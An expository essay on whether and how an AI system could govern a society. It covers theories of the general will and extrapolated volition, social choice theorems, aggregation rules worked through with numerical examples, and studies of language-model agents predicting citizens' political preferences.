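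Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, treats AI mainly as a danger to the general will. A few large companies control much of the technology. Tallent argues that it moves public debate onto private platforms, makes people's activities more individual, weakens both personal and collective will, and risks technological despotism. If this is right, a government system that learned citizens' wishes from their online behaviour would partly be learning wishes that other algorithms had shaped. Tallent proposes better education and media coverage about AI, public participation platforms, and a renewed social contract in which the public helps make decisions about the technology.

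The usual objection to the general will is that anyone who claims to know it can use it against actual people. Rousseau wrote that a person who refuses to obey it will be "forced to be free", and the historian J. L. Talmon later counted him among the sources of "totalitarian democracy". An AI system that announced the general will after analysing everybody's data would be hard to contradict.

Rousseau's defenders can reply that he gave no ruler this power. He held that the general will must come from all the citizens and apply to all of them, and that nobody can represent it. This is a good defence of Rousseau, but it means that an AI system cannot speak for the general will any more than a king can. On this view, AI could only inform citizens and perhaps run the platforms on which they vote.

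In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by starting from individuals. They define the "will of humanity" as the set of every person's considered preferences among possible futures. They decide against limiting this set to preferences that are coherent or that come out of collective deliberation. Nobody can then claim to speak for a collective will that no individual holds. But a city would still need a method for turning 200,000 people's preferences about its centre into a decision, and the paper leaves open which method to use.

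### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Korinek and Balwit quote his definition, which begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and also supposes that we were more like the people we wished to be and had grown up farther together. "Extrapolated" means the system works out how people's wishes would change under these conditions. "Coherent" means it acts only where the resulting wishes agree.

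Suppose a woman with asthma lives in the city centre and wants to keep the streets open to cars, because she blames her attacks on pollen. If she knew more, she would blame the traffic and want to close the centre. If she thought about it for longer, she would realise that this would send the cars past her sister's flat on the ring road, and she might prefer to charge drivers instead. She also wishes she cared more about strangers, and a version of her who did might accept a much higher charge than she would ever vote for. Each step seems reasonable, but she has never expressed the final wish. Using her informed preferences would mean correcting her beliefs and reasoning, while Yudkowsky's proposal would also change her character.

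This makes the result very difficult to check, because the people whose wishes it describes don't exist. A system that overruled actual citizens because of what improved versions of them would want would be close to Lechterman's algocrat. Those idealised wishes also may not form a coherent whole, since the disagreement Rawls describes is between reasonable people, and knowing more and thinking for longer might not end it.

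On disagreement, defenders reply that the system would do nothing where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. They can also point out that the alternative is to act on wishes that rest on plain mistakes, which the woman with asthma wouldn't want a government to do. Both points are fair, but citizens would have to trust the same system both to work out what they would wish for and to report whether those wishes agree.

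Small extrapolations are easier to test. The council could show residents the pollution figures, give them a weekend to discuss the ring road, and ask them again. Nobody can ask a version of the woman who has become a better person. A public system should probably extrapolate only as far as people can confirm the result for themselves.

### Who counts as a member

Each of these targets belongs to some group of people, and changing the group can change the decision. People's interests can count even when they have no say, as is normally the case for children.

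If the system surveys only adults, it learns about children's interests through their parents, if at all. This is a problem for a system that aims to satisfy preferences, because a two-year-old has no view on traffic, informed or not, even though its pollution can harm her lungs. A system that pursued interests could count that harm directly. One based on preferences would need a guardian to answer for her, and its designer would have to decide whether that answer counts in addition to the guardian's own.

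Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment covers everybody the system affects, so it includes non-citizens who live in the city and breathe the same air as everybody else. Konya and colleagues similarly suggest that a system for a local government should align with the people that government affects, which would also include commuters from the next town. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Under it, the designer can't list the collective's members until somebody has chosen the options and predicted their effects, because a closure affects different people from a charge. A register of residents is easier to check but leaves out the commuters.

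Korinek and Balwit distinguish alignment at the level of a group, a country and the world. A system can succeed at one level and fail at another. For example, a national AI system might clean up its country's air by moving the dirtiest factories across the border. They observe that larger groups usually agree on less. A club may be able to rank most of its options, but humanity as a whole agrees on only a few matters, such as avoiding its own extinction.

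This is a reason to keep the membership small, but Gabriel gives reasons to include some global principles. Governing a territory doesn't entitle anyone to use AI oppressively there, even with wide local support, and communities with decent but different principles can still conflict. One reasonable compromise is to protect outsiders from serious harm without giving them a share in every benefit.

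Future people can't answer surveys. The living may care about their grandchildren, but Gabriel notes that this concern is likely to weaken for more distant generations, and he thinks it better to count those people for their own sake. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment gives later periods less weight. If the weight falls by 3% a year, a benefit 50 years from now counts about 22% as much as the same benefit today, and one a century away counts less than 5% as much. Whoever sets this rate therefore decides how far unborn people count as members of the collective. Gabriel raises the same issue about animals.

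### Who writes it down

Somebody has to turn all this into a text. AI companies already write such texts, though for chatbots and software agents, not for governments. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the updates.

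OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They are supposed to follow a chain of command made up of its Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Anyone who builds an AI government has to answer those questions or give some public body the authority to answer them.

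Several projects have asked the public to help define the collective interest. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a process for collecting principles from the public and training a language model on them. About 1,000 Americans contributed through Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The resulting model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on its tasks.

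OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller study. For the latter, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who didn't read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

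The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI chose the prompts, every participant had to read English, and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the text.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new text specifies content for a broad audience and adds that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The summary also reports that many participants wanted more tailored political content and that a large share supported erotica for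 consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because it risked large-scale political targeting, and postponed the second until it had better safeguards.

These decisions may have been sensible, but OpenAI made them without asking participants to confirm the final proposals. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-authority rules. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a method and dataset that record the reasons behind people's rankings. That should make public input easier to interpret, but it doesn't give the public a vote on the text. A government would need to give its citizens the final decision, because they can't switch tax systems the way people who dislike a chatbot's principles can switch chatbots.

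It would also need to ask them more than once. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many teams in the programme found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day.

### What to settle before collecting data

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets three requirements for a target made of values. People must be able to understand the values, they must be clear enough for somebody to judge a system's behaviour by them, and there must be some way to combine or reconcile them. The designer of a system that decides for a whole society should be able to answer the following in writing before it receives any data:

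1. Who operates the system, and which body outside the operator's control can stop it from harming others?
2. Does it pursue intentions, preferences, interests or values, and which takes priority when they conflict? "The good of the city" is not an answer, because it fits both closing the centre and leaving it open.
3. May the system correct people's wishes? If so, which corrections may it make, and how can people confirm that the corrected wish is theirs?
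4. Whose interests count, and who has a say? The answer should mention children, resident non-citizens, commuters, people abroad and people not yet born, even if only to exclude them.
5. Who speaks for members who can't speak for themselves?
6. Which actions may the system never take, however many people would benefit?
7. What happens when members disagree and the text doesn't settle the matter? The system could leave things as they are or send the decision back to an elected body.
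8. Who drafts the text, who approves it, and how can citizens amend it later?

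## Choosing a rule for combining conflicting interests

Even after a society has agreed whose interests count and what an interest is, its members will want different policies. A government needs a rule for turning their conflicting interests into one decision. Such rules are the subject of *social choice theory*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of procedures for making collective decisions. The field's best-known results show that no rule can meet certain sets of requirements that seem reasonable. These results apply to parliaments as much as to AI systems.

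### A majority can go round in circles

Suppose a town can afford one new project and its three voters rank the options like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospital wing | School | Bypass |
| Bilal | School | Bypass | Hospital wing |
| Carla | Bypass | Hospital wing | School |

Ann and Carla prefer the hospital wing to the school, and Ann and Bilal prefer the school to the bypass. The majority should therefore prefer the hospital wing to the bypass, but Bilal and Carla prefer the bypass. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

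In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the town first votes between the school and the bypass, the school wins and then loses to the hospital wing. If it first votes between the hospital wing and the school, the hospital wing wins and then loses to the bypass. An AI system that compared the options two at a time would have the same problem. Even if it followed a published order, that order would decide the outcome instead of the voters.

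### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings avoids such trouble. The method takes everybody's ranking of the options and produces one ranking for the society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
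- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everybody prefers the hospital wing to the bypass, the hospital wing ranks above the bypass in the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the order of the hospital wing and the bypass in the result depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of the school.
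- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no person whose preference between two options always prevails, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second condition, as it did in the town.

In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is a person whose ranking is one of the method's inputs and whose strict preferences always agree with the result. This person need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions of his own and always copies whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three, their two votes are a majority, so Zelig always wins and is a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he only follows others. An AI system that ignored everybody's rankings and imposed its own would be a dictator in the ordinary sense but not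 in Arrow's, because its ranking isn't one of the inputs. It would break the weak Pareto condition instead.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that every AI government is a dictatorship. The political scientist William Riker concluded from it that democracy is incoherent if it means government by the will of the people. If he is right, an AI system can't find that will either. His critics reply that nobody should demand all five conditions at once.

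### Two ways round the theorem

One way to choose a rule is to stop requiring that it work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose five citizens want tax rates of 15%, 18%, 22%, 25% and 40%, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycle when the number of voters is odd. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, here 22%. This works well for a single tax rate, but a whole budget has no such natural order. There is some evidence that discussion brings people's rankings closer to the pattern Black assumed.

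The other way is to use more information than rankings, which leave out most of what matters in a conflict of interests. In another example from the encyclopedia, Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and the government considers giving some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter is against it. If their fortunes were swapped, the government would be taking from a poor man to give to a rich one, but Paul would still be for it and Peter would still be against it. A method that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two cases.

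Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength isn't enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If Ann and Bilal each rate the hospital wing out of ten, the impossibility remains unless Ann's 8 can be compared with Bilal's. When ratings are comparable, workable rules exist. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking therefore suggests reading Arrow's theorem as a warning against judging a society's welfare from individual rankings alone.

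Researchers still dispute whether social choice strictly needs such comparisons. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concludes that the claim that it needs them is false on a narrow reading but right when suitably revised. Some methods avoid them by giving up Arrow's independence condition. For example, a method can favour divisions in which nobody would rather have somebody else's share, which requires knowing only each person's own preferences. But a government still has to make such comparisons if it wants to know whether a tax hurts the poor more than it helps the rich.

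### One formula, three governments

For a government that can make these comparisons, Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a family of formulas called power means. If *N* people rate an outcome and person *i* gives it the rating $u_i$, the society's welfare is

$$W_q = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

The number *q* determines how much the badly off count. When *q* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *q* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies all *N* ratings together and takes the *N*th root. As *q* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the rating of the worst-off person.

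Suppose a society of 100 people must choose one of three policies. Group A has 60 people, group B has 30 and group C has 10. The ratings are invented.

| Policy | Group A (60 people) | Group B (30) | Group C (10) | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 | 1 | **6.40** | 5.64 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.90 | **5.89** | 5 |
| Z | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.50 | **5.5** |

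Given the same data and making no mistakes, a government that uses the average chooses X, one that uses the geometric mean chooses Y, and one that uses the worst-off rule chooses Z. Under X, most people do very well but group C lives in misery, while under Z everybody is equally and modestly satisfied. Whoever sets *q* therefore makes a political choice before the system receives any data.

Y wins for every value of *q* from about 0.26 down to about −23, so Z wins only if the society gives the worst-off almost absolute priority. A designer can run this check on any real decision and publish the result. If one policy wins across every value that people seriously defend, they can stop arguing about *q*. In this example the winner changes between 1 and 0, so the choice of *q* still matters.

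The choice of *q* also depends on what the ratings mean. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out which comparisons each rule needs. The average needs comparable gains and losses, so that two points lost by Ann matter as much as two points gained by Bilal. The worst-off rule needs only comparable levels, to identify who is worst off. The geometric mean needs ratios, so that a rating of 8 means eight times as much satisfaction as a rating of 1, which requires a true zero.

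The geometric mean depends on where the rating scale starts. If we add 10 to every rating in the table, the average still picks X and the worst-off rule still picks Z, but the geometric mean switches from Y to X (16.2 against 15.9). A government using the geometric mean would therefore choose a different policy if its survey ran from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10. On a scale that includes 0, the geometric mean also gives everybody a veto, because one rating of 0 brings a policy's score to 0.

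### For the average and for the worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments in the 1950s for maximising average welfare. In the first, you choose a policy without knowing which of the 100 people you will be, with an equal chance of being each of them. Policy X then gives you a 60% chance of 8, a 30% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 1. Harsanyi argued that a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected welfare, and the expected welfare of X is 6.4, the same as its average.

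Harsanyi's second argument replaces the thought experiment with three assumptions. Each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, the society's preferences do too, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever everybody in it is. Harsanyi proved that the society's welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, which is impressive because none of the assumptions involves adding utilities. If everybody gets the same weight, the sum ranks policies in the same order as the average does.

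Critics have questioned two of its steps. Sen pointed out that the utilities in the proof describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well their lives go. Peter Diamond questioned whether a society should treat gambles as an individual does. If two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but a society that maximises expected total welfare would be indifferent.

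Rawls's veil of ignorance resembles Harsanyi's first argument, but Rawls reached a different conclusion. He argued that people behind the veil wouldn't know the probabilities and couldn't undo a bad result, so they would make sure the worst position was tolerable. If a rating of 1 means having no home and too little food, many people would refuse policy X even with a 90% chance of avoiding it. Rawls also objected that adding up welfare treats a society like one person. Somebody may accept an hour of pain at the dentist for years of healthy teeth, but under X group C has the pain and group A gets the teeth. (He applied his principle to a society's basic institutions, and to goods such as income and opportunity, not to satisfaction ratings for single policies.)

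Taken literally, the worst-off rule is hard to accept. Choosing Z over Y takes half a point from each of 90 people to give half a point to each of ten. The rule would take just as much from the 90 to give one worst-off person a hundredth of a point. Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by such a principle could never cross a road, because a car might hit them. The rule is also hard to apply using a survey, since a sample can easily miss the worst-off person.

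The geometric mean is a compromise that gives priority to the poorest while still counting gains to everyone else. Raising somebody from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising somebody from 4 to 8. Some value of *q* between 1 and a moderately negative number is probably easier to defend than either extreme, but the arguments don't establish which value is best.

### Private life and rights

Every rule so far would follow a unanimous preference, but Sen showed in 1970 that doing so can conflict with even a little individual liberty.

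His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, one of them a prude. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude will not and the other man will. But both men would prefer the prude to read it instead. Following that shared preference would mean making the prude read a book he does not want to read, so a rule cannot both follow it and respect each man's private choice.

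A government that collected wishes about everything would often face this conflict, because people have wishes about their neighbours' religion, diet and love lives. One answer is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Another is to let the two men strike a bargain, though someone would then have to enforce it by checking that the prude did the reading. The designer has to decide which principle takes priority. The simplest option is to list matters on which the system makes no decisions, which settles the conflict in favour of liberty.

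Rights can limit the system more generally. The philosopher Robert Nozick treated them as *side constraints*, which rule out certain actions however much good they would do. Suppose policy X is a reservoir that supplies group A with water but floods group C's homes without compensation. Choosing the policy with the highest average score would still select X, at 6.4. If people have a right not to lose their homes without compensation, X is ruled out before anyone calculates an average. Choosing by the average then selects Y, as choosing by the geometric mean does.

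Under the assumptions of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system, rights, like the AI's own judgement, can only break ties. A policy that violated somebody's rights would still win if it scored a hundredth of a point more than one that didn't. Protection for rights therefore has to come from the list of actions the system may take, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave it to the society to decide which decisions to delegate.

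Protecting rights still leaves difficult choices. Every road exposes people to some risk of death, so an absolute right against such risks would forbid roads. Rights also conflict, and many people would allow the government to flood ten homes to save a city. A court can weigh such cases one at a time, but an AI system would need either a precise text to apply or a court to refer them to.

### Why people may not tell the truth

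So far, people have rated and ranked the options honestly. Suppose the 100 people rank X, Y and Z instead of rating them, and the government uses the *Borda count*. This gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Y wins with 130 points, while X gets 120 and Z gets 50.

Everybody in group A ranks X first and Y second. If eleven of them pretend that Y is their last choice, Y loses eleven points and X wins by 120 to 119. The result flips even though nobody has changed the order in which they rank X and Y, so the Borda count also fails Arrow's independence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied indignantly to the objection that voters could manipulate his scheme by saying it was for honest people.

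In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem is general. If a method uses rankings to pick one winner, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides the winner or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers methods that use ratings, as long as they involve no randomness.

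People can gain by exaggerating their ratings. Suppose the government averages ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. If group B rates Y at 10 and X at 1, Y beats X by 7.1 to 5.2. Group A can respond by rating X at 10 and Y at 1, and X wins again. Once everybody exaggerates, the ratings amount to a majority vote between X and Y, and the government loses the information about strength of preference that it needed to get round Arrow's theorem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention honest reporting as a possible property of a rule, but don't include it among the five they require.

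The tax example is an exception. If the government adopts the median of the five rates, the citizen who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 100%, because the median is still 22%. If it adopted the average, the same exaggeration would raise the tax from 24% to 36%. A designer who worries about manipulation should therefore prefer the median when the possible answers have a natural order. But the median protects minorities poorly. In the three-policy example, the median rating of X is 8 however miserable X makes group C.

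### What researchers on AI alignment recommend

Chatbot developers already have to combine conflicting preferences. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

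The standard training method contains a voting rule, whether or not its developers intended one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box" and warns that it brings in known faults of voting rules, including vulnerability to manipulation.

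Near-duplicate options cause another of these faults. Suppose a fourth policy, almost identical to X, is added to X, Y and Z, and everybody ranks it just below X. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X now gets 220 points and Y gets 170, although Y would have won without the copy. A government whose AI system drafted the options could change the result by drafting one of them twice, even by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness.

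Real reward models are less flexible, which can make the problem worse. A simple model scores every answer with the same few parameters, so fitting most of the comparisons may mean getting some of the others wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

They also explain why simple comparisons can't measure welfare. In the three-policy example, 60% of people prefer X to Y, and they would still do so if group C's rating for X were 4.9 instead of 1, so the vote doesn't show how bad X is for that group. Applying a rule that favours equality takes more than one comparison from each person, but under certain assumptions two are enough, because the pattern of a person's answers shows their type of preferences. Asking each person for a second comparison is the most useful recommendation for a government, since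 it takes little extra effort. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to build objectives other than total welfare into AI systems.

When majorities form a cycle, some researchers recommend a lottery. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the town's case, each project gets a one-in-three chance. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches this rule. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person gives a single comparison, the worst-case loss of average welfare under maximal lotteries is close to the smallest that any rule can achieve. However, a maximal lottery wouldn't help group C. Policy X beats both Y and Z in a majority vote,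 so the lottery would choose X with certainty.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss training several models for different groups instead of one for everybody. That suits chatbots, but it works for a government only where people can live under different policies. A country can't build the reservoir for group A and also keep the valley unflooded for group C.

### What more data and more intelligence can do

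A more intelligent system could make these conflicts rarer by finding better options. If it found a fourth policy that gave group A 8 and groups B and C 6 each, that policy would rank first under the average, the geometric mean and the worst-off rule, and nobody would be worse off than under X, Y or Z. This is a strong reason to use AI in drafting policy. But when no such improvement is left, every change that helps one group hurts another.

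The theorems don't depend on ignorance or slow thinking. Arrow's theorem already assumes that the method has everybody's complete ranking, so more rankings don't help, although welfare ratings that can be compared between people do. The conflict in Sen's example arises even though both men know exactly what they want. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result would no longer apply if a system could measure welfare directly instead of asking people, but people who knew it was measuring them could change their behaviour. Better AI might also help them work out which lies would benefit them.

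No amount of data can determine *q*, because the data measure how satisfied people are, while *q* sets how much each person's satisfaction counts. The society could vote on *q*, but if people already know which group they belong to, the 60 members of group A will vote for the average, because it gives them policy X. It would be fairer to hold the vote before anyone knows which policies are coming, as happens with a good constitution, and to require more than a bare majority for any later change.

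## Finding out what people want

Every rule for combining people's wishes needs those wishes as input. A government could infer them from what people do, ask people in surveys and votes, let personal software agents answer on people's behalf, or have people discuss an issue before they answer. These methods can give different results. If a government were deciding whether to ban gambling adverts, phone records might show that people bet a lot, a survey might find a small majority for the ban, and people who had spent a weekend discussing the issue might prefer to ban the adverts only before ten at night.

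### Traces of behaviour

A data democracy like Susskind's would have to link records to individuals, work out which wishes best explain each person's choices, and add up the results. This would take none of the citizens' time, and phones and shops already keep most of the records. But citizens would lose privacy, since the government would have to know where everybody goes and what they buy.

Behaviour is useful evidence because people can say they want something without acting on it. Someone may tell a pollster that she supports local shops and then buy everything online. But people often do things that they don't endorse, such as the trolling and impulse-buying that Lechterman mentions. A click takes a second and the reward is immediate, while the regret comes later. A man who bets on football 300 times a year may also have asked his bank to block payments to betting sites. A system that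 counts actions would record 300 in favour of gambling and one against, although the request to the bank is probably the better guide to which gambling law he would vote for.

An AI system could give more weight to choices that people make calmly and in advance, but somebody would have to decide which choices those are. The system would also have more data on some people than on others. A man who gambles might leave 300 betting records while his neighbour, who never bets, leaves none, though she may have a strong opinion about gambling adverts.

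Even a system that measured people's wishes perfectly would count some that are based on mistakes. Mistakes that people make independently tend to cancel out in a large group, but shared mistakes remain however much data the system collects. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would favour the ban on gambling adverts if they knew the facts, but 15 of them oppose it because they wrongly believe the adverts pay for the local football pitches. The system finds 45 in favour, and the government drops the ban.

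Hatred distorts the sum even when it doesn't rest on a mistake about facts. Suppose 900 people dislike a religious minority, and each would be one point more satisfied if the council closed its prayer hall. The 80 people who worship there would each lose ten points. Closing the hall would add 900 points and remove 800, so total satisfaction would rise even if none of the 900 ever goes near it. A survey can pick up the same hostility, but people who would hide it from an interviewer may reveal it in their online searches. A right to worship would stop the council from closing the hall, but the hostility would still count in decisions that no right covers, such as where to put a bus stop.

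### Surveys and votes

In a survey, researchers draw a random sample, ask everybody in it the same questions, and adjust the answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and sex. Surveying 1,000 people for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours of their time. A sample of that size usually gives a result within about three percentage points of the true figure, so a result of 51% in favour of a ban can't show that a majority wants it.

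Surveys also miss people who refuse to answer, and some of those who do answer aren't honest. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of chatbots as voting advisers, considers whether people in a German election survey were reluctant to admit voting for the AfD, a far-right party. Other respondents give opinions on subjects they have never thought about, and might have answered differently if the question had been reworded.

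A vote needs less interpretation. Each citizen answers the same question on a secret ballot and officials count the answers, so nobody has to infer what a voter wants on that question. But national votes are expensive, so governments hold few of them. Lechterman adds that votes are subject to cognitive biases and that in many societies some citizens face barriers to voting.

### Personal agents that answer for a citizen

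Personal agents like Hidalgo's digital twins would make it practical to consult everybody on everything. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes an agent that casts its owner's vote on every bill, while the owner decides how much freedom to give it and can step in at any time.

Somebody would then hold a detailed model of every citizen's politics. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their secrets online, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This is not very reassuring, because a husband or an employer who got access to a woman's agent could ask it how she would vote, whereas a secret ballot protects her from both.

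*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of how well such agents predict people's choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with facts such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. They then had the models predict the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts.

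The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68% of the time, and three of the others were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers had chosen one of Lula's policies, for example, every model correctly predicted at least 80% of the choices, and the rule 71%. But the rule is easy to beat and can't predict anything when both policies come from the same candidate. In those cases the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

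The agents in this test weren't very personal, because a model given only a person's age, education and similar details makes the same prediction for everyone who shares them. The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%. The predictions helped less as more people answered for themselves. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, and swapping the order of two policies could change a model's answer. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for use in a full system of this kind.

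### Later tests on individuals

More personal data should make the agents better, and Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each agent its owner's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. Owners had spent almost two and a half hours on these questions on average. Then 1,784 of the owners took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with their agents' answers on 164 outcomes. An accuracy of 1 would mean that every answer matched, while an answer one step out on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

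| What the agent knew about its owner | Accuracy | Correlation with the owner's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, but a language model answered | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long questionnaire made the agents no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. It did help them predict how people differ from one another. The correlation, which measures whether people who are keener than others on, say, a new tax also have keener agents, rose from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still low, and correlations were lower on political questions than on others. Accuracy was higher for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. The agents were also more accepting than the people they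 represented of companies that use algorithms to hire staff, so a parliament of such agents might approve of government by AI more readily than the citizens would.

Interviews may work better than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results for agents built from interviews and tested on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They were 83% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for agents that knew only demographics. Adjusting for people's inconsistency is fair, because an agent can't be expected to know someone's mind better than she does, but it makes the scores higher than the raw accuracy. The raw figures in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) vary widely between questions, including those about public spending, which a national budget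 largely consists of. The agents predicted 70% of answers about spending on health, 44% of those about roads and 33% of those about space exploration. These questions offer three answers (the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount), so on space the agents did no better than guessing.

Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the test questions overlapped with what people had already told the interviewer. Each interview also took two hours. An AI interviewer could keep the price down, but interviewing every adult in a country with 50 million of them would still take 100 million hours of their time.

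An agent could limit its mistakes by voting only when it is confident. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this approach with agents that filled in surveys on behalf of paid workers. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the agents handed 48.9% of the questions back to the workers. At that rate, a citizen whose parliament votes on 200 bills a year would have to decide nearly 100 of them herself. When the agents answered, they were off by about one point on average on a seven-point scale, enough to turn mild support into indifference.

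### Minorities and other groups

A government may not need to know what each person wants if it can predict totals, and groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that predicts how groups answer survey questions. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic data.

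But an accurate total can hide large errors about particular groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how thousands of Americans had voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly, and its estimate of the Democrats' overall share was off by only about three points. Yet it overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by 13.5 points. That estimate rests on just 89 people, but the errors for larger groups were also serious. The model underestimated the Democratic share among men by 10.6 points and, in effect relying on stereotypes, made the gap between men and women about three times as wide as it was.

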